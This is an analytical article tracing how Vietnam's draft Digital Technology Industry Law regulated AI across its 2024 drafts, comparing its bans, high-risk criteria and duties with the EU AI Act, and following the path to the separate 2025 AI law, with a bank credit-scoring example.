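The proposal outline covered AI in part of an article on new products. MIC left the definition of AI products blank and cited the European Union's draft AI Act for a list of high-risk systems. The EU law regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, places strict duties on a list of high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, and regulates other systems much less. MIC borrowed from the EU law again in both of its 2024 drafts, but took different parts each time.

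### The July section

The July 2024 draft covered AI in the last section of Chapter IV, Articles 81 to 85. Two of the five articles were about promotion and ethics. MIC was to write a five-year programme for developing and using AI, and the draft encouraged small and medium-sized suppliers to try their systems in the sandbox. MIC would also issue ethical principles, which other ministries could turn into guidance for their own fields.

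The Vietnamese definition of an AI system followed the EU's almost phrase by phrase, except that it described a system based on machine learning (*học máy*) where the EU's has a "machine-based system". This may be a translation slip, but it would have excluded systems that reason from rules and knowledge that people have encoded, some of which the EU law covers.

Article 83 banned seven practices:

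- influencing people with techniques they cannot perceive, or with manipulation or deception, so that they make harmful decisions;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability, or economic or social circumstances;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to harm out of proportion to the behaviour;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile or personality assessment alone;
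- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer sensitive facts about them.

These are the first seven of the eight practices in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in the same order. MIC left out the eighth, which restricts police use of real-time facial recognition and similar identification in public places. MIC also loosened the ban on predicting crime. The EU exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime, while the July text exempted systems that supported any assessment directly related to preventing and fighting crime under existing law. That would cover most systems a police force might want to buy. Both changes favoured the police, and MIC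 did not explain either in the draft.

The July text specified which AI systems were banned but was much vaguer about those it allowed. Article 84 sorted systems by their risk to health, rights, safety, property and important infrastructure, but it did not set any levels. MIC would decide later which systems belonged at which level and what their makers had to do, so companies could not tell from the draft what rules their ordinary products would have to follow.

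### Chapter VI of version 4.0

In August MIC gave AI its own chapter. It had four articles, one fewer than the section it replaced.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Five-year programme and encouragement to join the sandbox | One line in the law's general policies, on safe and trustworthy AI |
| Ethics | Principles for MIC to issue | Principles in the law itself |
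| Bans | Seven detailed practices | One clause in the law's general list of prohibited acts |
| High-risk systems | Levels for MIC to set | Criteria in the law, with details for the Government to set |
| Duties | For MIC to set | Separate lists for developers, providers and users |
| Labels on AI output | Machine-readable | Form for MIC to decide |

Version 4.0 opens the chapter with the principle that AI should put people at the centre, raise productivity, protect people's rights, not replace people, and remain under human control. Read strictly, the principle would be hard to satisfy, since AI often raises productivity by doing work that people used to do. But the article sets no penalty, so it works more as a statement of intent.

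A single provision, Article 7(5), replaced the seven bans. It prohibits developing, providing or using AI to manipulate, deceive or discriminate, to violate privacy or human rights, or to harm the interests of organisations and individuals. This is broader than the July list in some respects, because it covers development and does not require significant harm. But it depends on the purpose of the system. The July text would have prohibited a company from collecting millions of faces from the internet to sell a security product, whereas under Article 7(5) the company could argue that it did not intend to violate anyone's privacy.

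#### What counted as high-risk

Article 61 included criteria for both harm and scale. A system was high-risk if it could endanger health, safety, or people's lawful rights and interests. The scale criteria were high potential impact, wide reach, a large number of users, and a large amount of computation used in training.

The EU AI Act covers training computation in a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Version 4.0 put computation in the same sentence as harm to health and gave no threshold for computation or the number of users. It is also unclear whether a system had to meet the criteria for both scale and harm to be high-risk. If scale alone was enough, the category would include a popular translation app, but requiring both would exclude a dangerous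 diagnostic tool used in a single hospital.

Three kinds of system were exempt: those that performed a narrow task, those that improved work a person had already finished, and those that detected and flagged departures from earlier results. The EU AI Act has similar exemptions, but with two limits that MIC left out. Under the Act, the narrow task must be "procedural", such as sorting documents into categories, and a system that profiles individuals can never be exempt. These limits matter because most commercial AI systems perform one fairly narrow task.

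#### Who had to do what

Article 62 gave developers eight duties. They had to:

1. ensure that users were treated equally and fairly;
2. protect personal information and handle requests to see, correct or delete it;
3. warn users about certain safety and security risks;
4. assess and explain safety risks, and set up monitoring and technical audits;
5. check regularly for vulnerabilities and keep logs;
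6. assess safety before supplying the system;
7. maintain the quality, accuracy and diversity of training data;
8. help providers to fix problems.

Providers, meaning those with direct authority to manage a system, had the first six duties as well. They also had to give users full information about the system and deal with requests from users, developers and other people concerned. Users only had to follow the law.

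None of these duties depended on risk. The developer of a spam filter had the same duties as the developer of a surgical robot, so classifying a system as high-risk changed nothing in the chapter itself. Article 68 allowed the Government to set detailed criteria for high-risk systems and to specify responsibilities and exemptions from liability, so a decree might have made the duties vary with risk. The EU, by contrast, attaches most of its AI duties to the high-risk category.

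### Who decided on a chapter

The two drafts show only the change of text. They do not identify who proposed a chapter or why.

MIC split up Chapter IV of the July text and made its last three sections, on the sandbox, semiconductors and AI, into Chapters IV, V and VI, in the same order. Since two other subjects also got their own chapters, the change may have had as much to do with tidying the bill as with any new view of AI.

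According to *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, an article in the trade publication Điện tử Ứng dụng, the chapter was meant to encourage the development and use of AI while reducing the risks, so that people would use the technology responsibly, trust it and be safe. These aims are reasons to have rules on AI, but a section of five articles could have served them equally well.

When the bill reached the Standing Committee in October 2024, the emphasis was on growth. Vietnam Hội nhập described it as a framework to drive innovation in key areas such as semiconductors and AI. The best argument for dealing with AI in an industry law was that the same statute could offer AI firms incentives and trials, and set some limits in return. MIC also already had a bill under way, whereas a separate law would have needed its own proposal and a place on the legislative programme.

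The weakness of this approach is that an industry law focuses on companies that make and sell technology, while much of the harm from AI would arise in the banks, hospitals and public offices that use it to make decisions about people.

### Objections from lawyers and the recording industry

The law firm BMVN made the most detailed criticism of Chapter VI in its paper for the August workshop, *Tham luận Hội thảo lấy ý kiến góp ý* (2024). BMVN fairly criticized the definition of high-risk systems as so vague that it might be unenforceable, because it set no threshold for users, impact or computation.

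The firm's remedies were less consistent. It argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, and recommended Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses. But it also proposed limiting the category to advanced systems with potentially large effects, such as generative AI, which is a type of technology rather than a use. This second proposal might exclude software that decides who gets a job interview, which Annex III covers, and include a program that writes poems.

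BMVN also objected that developers and providers had the same six duties, even when their systems were not high-risk. It thought developers who built on open-source software might lack the technical means to carry out the monitoring duties, and asked for exemptions for some of them. A complete exemption would have gone too far, because a company that adapts an open-source model can still test its own product before selling it, even if it can't inspect how the model was trained.

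The firm's other requests were more modest:

- MIC should delete the two duties that dealt with personal information, since a 2023 decree already covered personal data.
- Providers should be able to refuse unreasonable requests.
- Users should have to follow the provider's instructions, disclose AI-generated content in some cases, and bear full legal responsibility for illegal use.

The last of these would have filled a gap, since version 4.0 had almost no obligations for users. It would also have shifted some responsibility away from the companies the chapter was supposed to regulate.

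BMVN asked who had to apply the labels and whether a forecast or recommendation counted as an AI-generated product. The July text had defined such products as images, video, sound, text and other digital content, but version 4.0 omitted the definition. The firm considered labels on text technically unfeasible. It preferred the approach of a law in the US state of Colorado that requires companies to tell consumers they are dealing with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. Such a notice would help chatbot users but would not reach people who later came across a fake video.

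BMVN also found the prohibited acts in Article 7 too broad, and suggested that MIC look at the EU's list of eight banned practices. MIC had already included seven of them in the July draft and then removed them.

The recording industry federation IFPI raised a different problem, the use of copyrighted material to train AI. Chapter VI required developers to ensure that training data was accurate and diverse, but not that they had permission to use it, so a developer could have met that duty with pirated songs. Article 7 prohibited infringing intellectual property but did not settle whether training on a song without permission was an infringement. No reply from MIC to IFPI is on record.

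### An illustration: a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a Vietnamese bank buys a machine-learning system from a software company. The system uses an applicant's income and repayment history to predict whether they will repay a loan, and the bank's staff approve or refuse the application based on that prediction. Such systems are common, and the EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use.

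Under the July 2024 draft, the system would clearly have counted as AI, and the bank could have used it. The ban on social scoring would not have applied, because repayment history is relevant to a loan. If the bank had added data on applicants' friends and social media posts, it would have come much closer to breaking the ban, by using behaviour from one context to treat people badly in another. The bank would not have known its other duties until MIC issued the risk levels.

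Version 4.0 would have made the same case harder to judge. A wrong score can lead the bank to refuse someone a loan, so the system could harm people's lawful interests and meet the first criterion for high risk. But the bank could reply that scoring loan applications is a narrow task, and therefore exempt. Version 4.0 had no equivalent of the EU's rule on profiling, which would defeat that argument.

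The classification would not have changed the bank's duties under the chapter. The software company would have been the developer, but the bank would probably have been a provider because it managed the system directly. As a provider, it would have had to assess the system's safety and keep logs of the system's development and management.

Applicants scored by a bank's AI system would have had little protection. The duty of fair treatment covered "users", which would have meant the bank or its staff, not the applicants. Article 7(5) prohibited using AI in order to discriminate, so it would not have covered a system that unintentionally marked down people from poor provinces.

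### The 2025 revisions and a separate law

AI kept its own chapter as the bill passed from one body to another, and the reviewing committee (Ủy ban KH,CN&MT) added AI to the law's statement of scope. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số*, the text for the ninth session, moved AI from Chapter VI to Chapter IV.

The chapter now began with articles on principles, a strategy for AI research, development and use, and the management of AI systems. The strategy restored some of the AI promotion that MIC had cut the previous August. The title of the article on principles now mentioned deploying AI as well as developing, providing and using it. This small addition was useful because "deploying" is a more accurate word than "providing" for what the bank in the example does.

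The DTI Law's AI rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* describes them as "initial provisions", though they made Vietnam one of the first countries in the region with specific legislation on AI.

By October 2025, MOST was consulting on a separate AI law that would supersede the AI rules in the DTI Law. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released* (2025), the consultation ran until 20 October and the new law was to take effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as the rules it would replace. On that timetable, the DTI Law's AI rules would never have applied.

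The October draft would also have left a gap, because its provisions on prohibited acts and the sandbox would have applied only after 12 months, and its duties for high-risk systems only after 18. If officials had classed the bank's system as high-risk, the bank would have had until July 2027 to comply. But the draft's basic principles for all AI activities included fairness and non-discrimination, which was more promising for loan applicants than a duty owed only to users.

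The National Assembly of Vietnam passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence (*Luật 134/2025/QH15*) on 10 December 2025, less than two months after the consultation closed. The law commits the state to measures in proportion to risk, and encourages supervised trials and voluntary compliance. The duties in version 4.0 had lacked this proportionality. The law also has social aims that were absent from the AI provisions in MIC's two drafts, including wider access to AI for disabled people, the poor and ethnic minorities, and the preservation of national culture. It gives priority to investment in data, computing power and shared AI platforms of national importance.

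The final law took effect on 1 March 2026, two months later than MOST had planned. Unless a provision of the new law displaced the DTI Law's AI rules sooner, this delay meant they were in force in January and February 2026. If the Assembly kept the October draft's plan to supersede them, they lasted 59 days.
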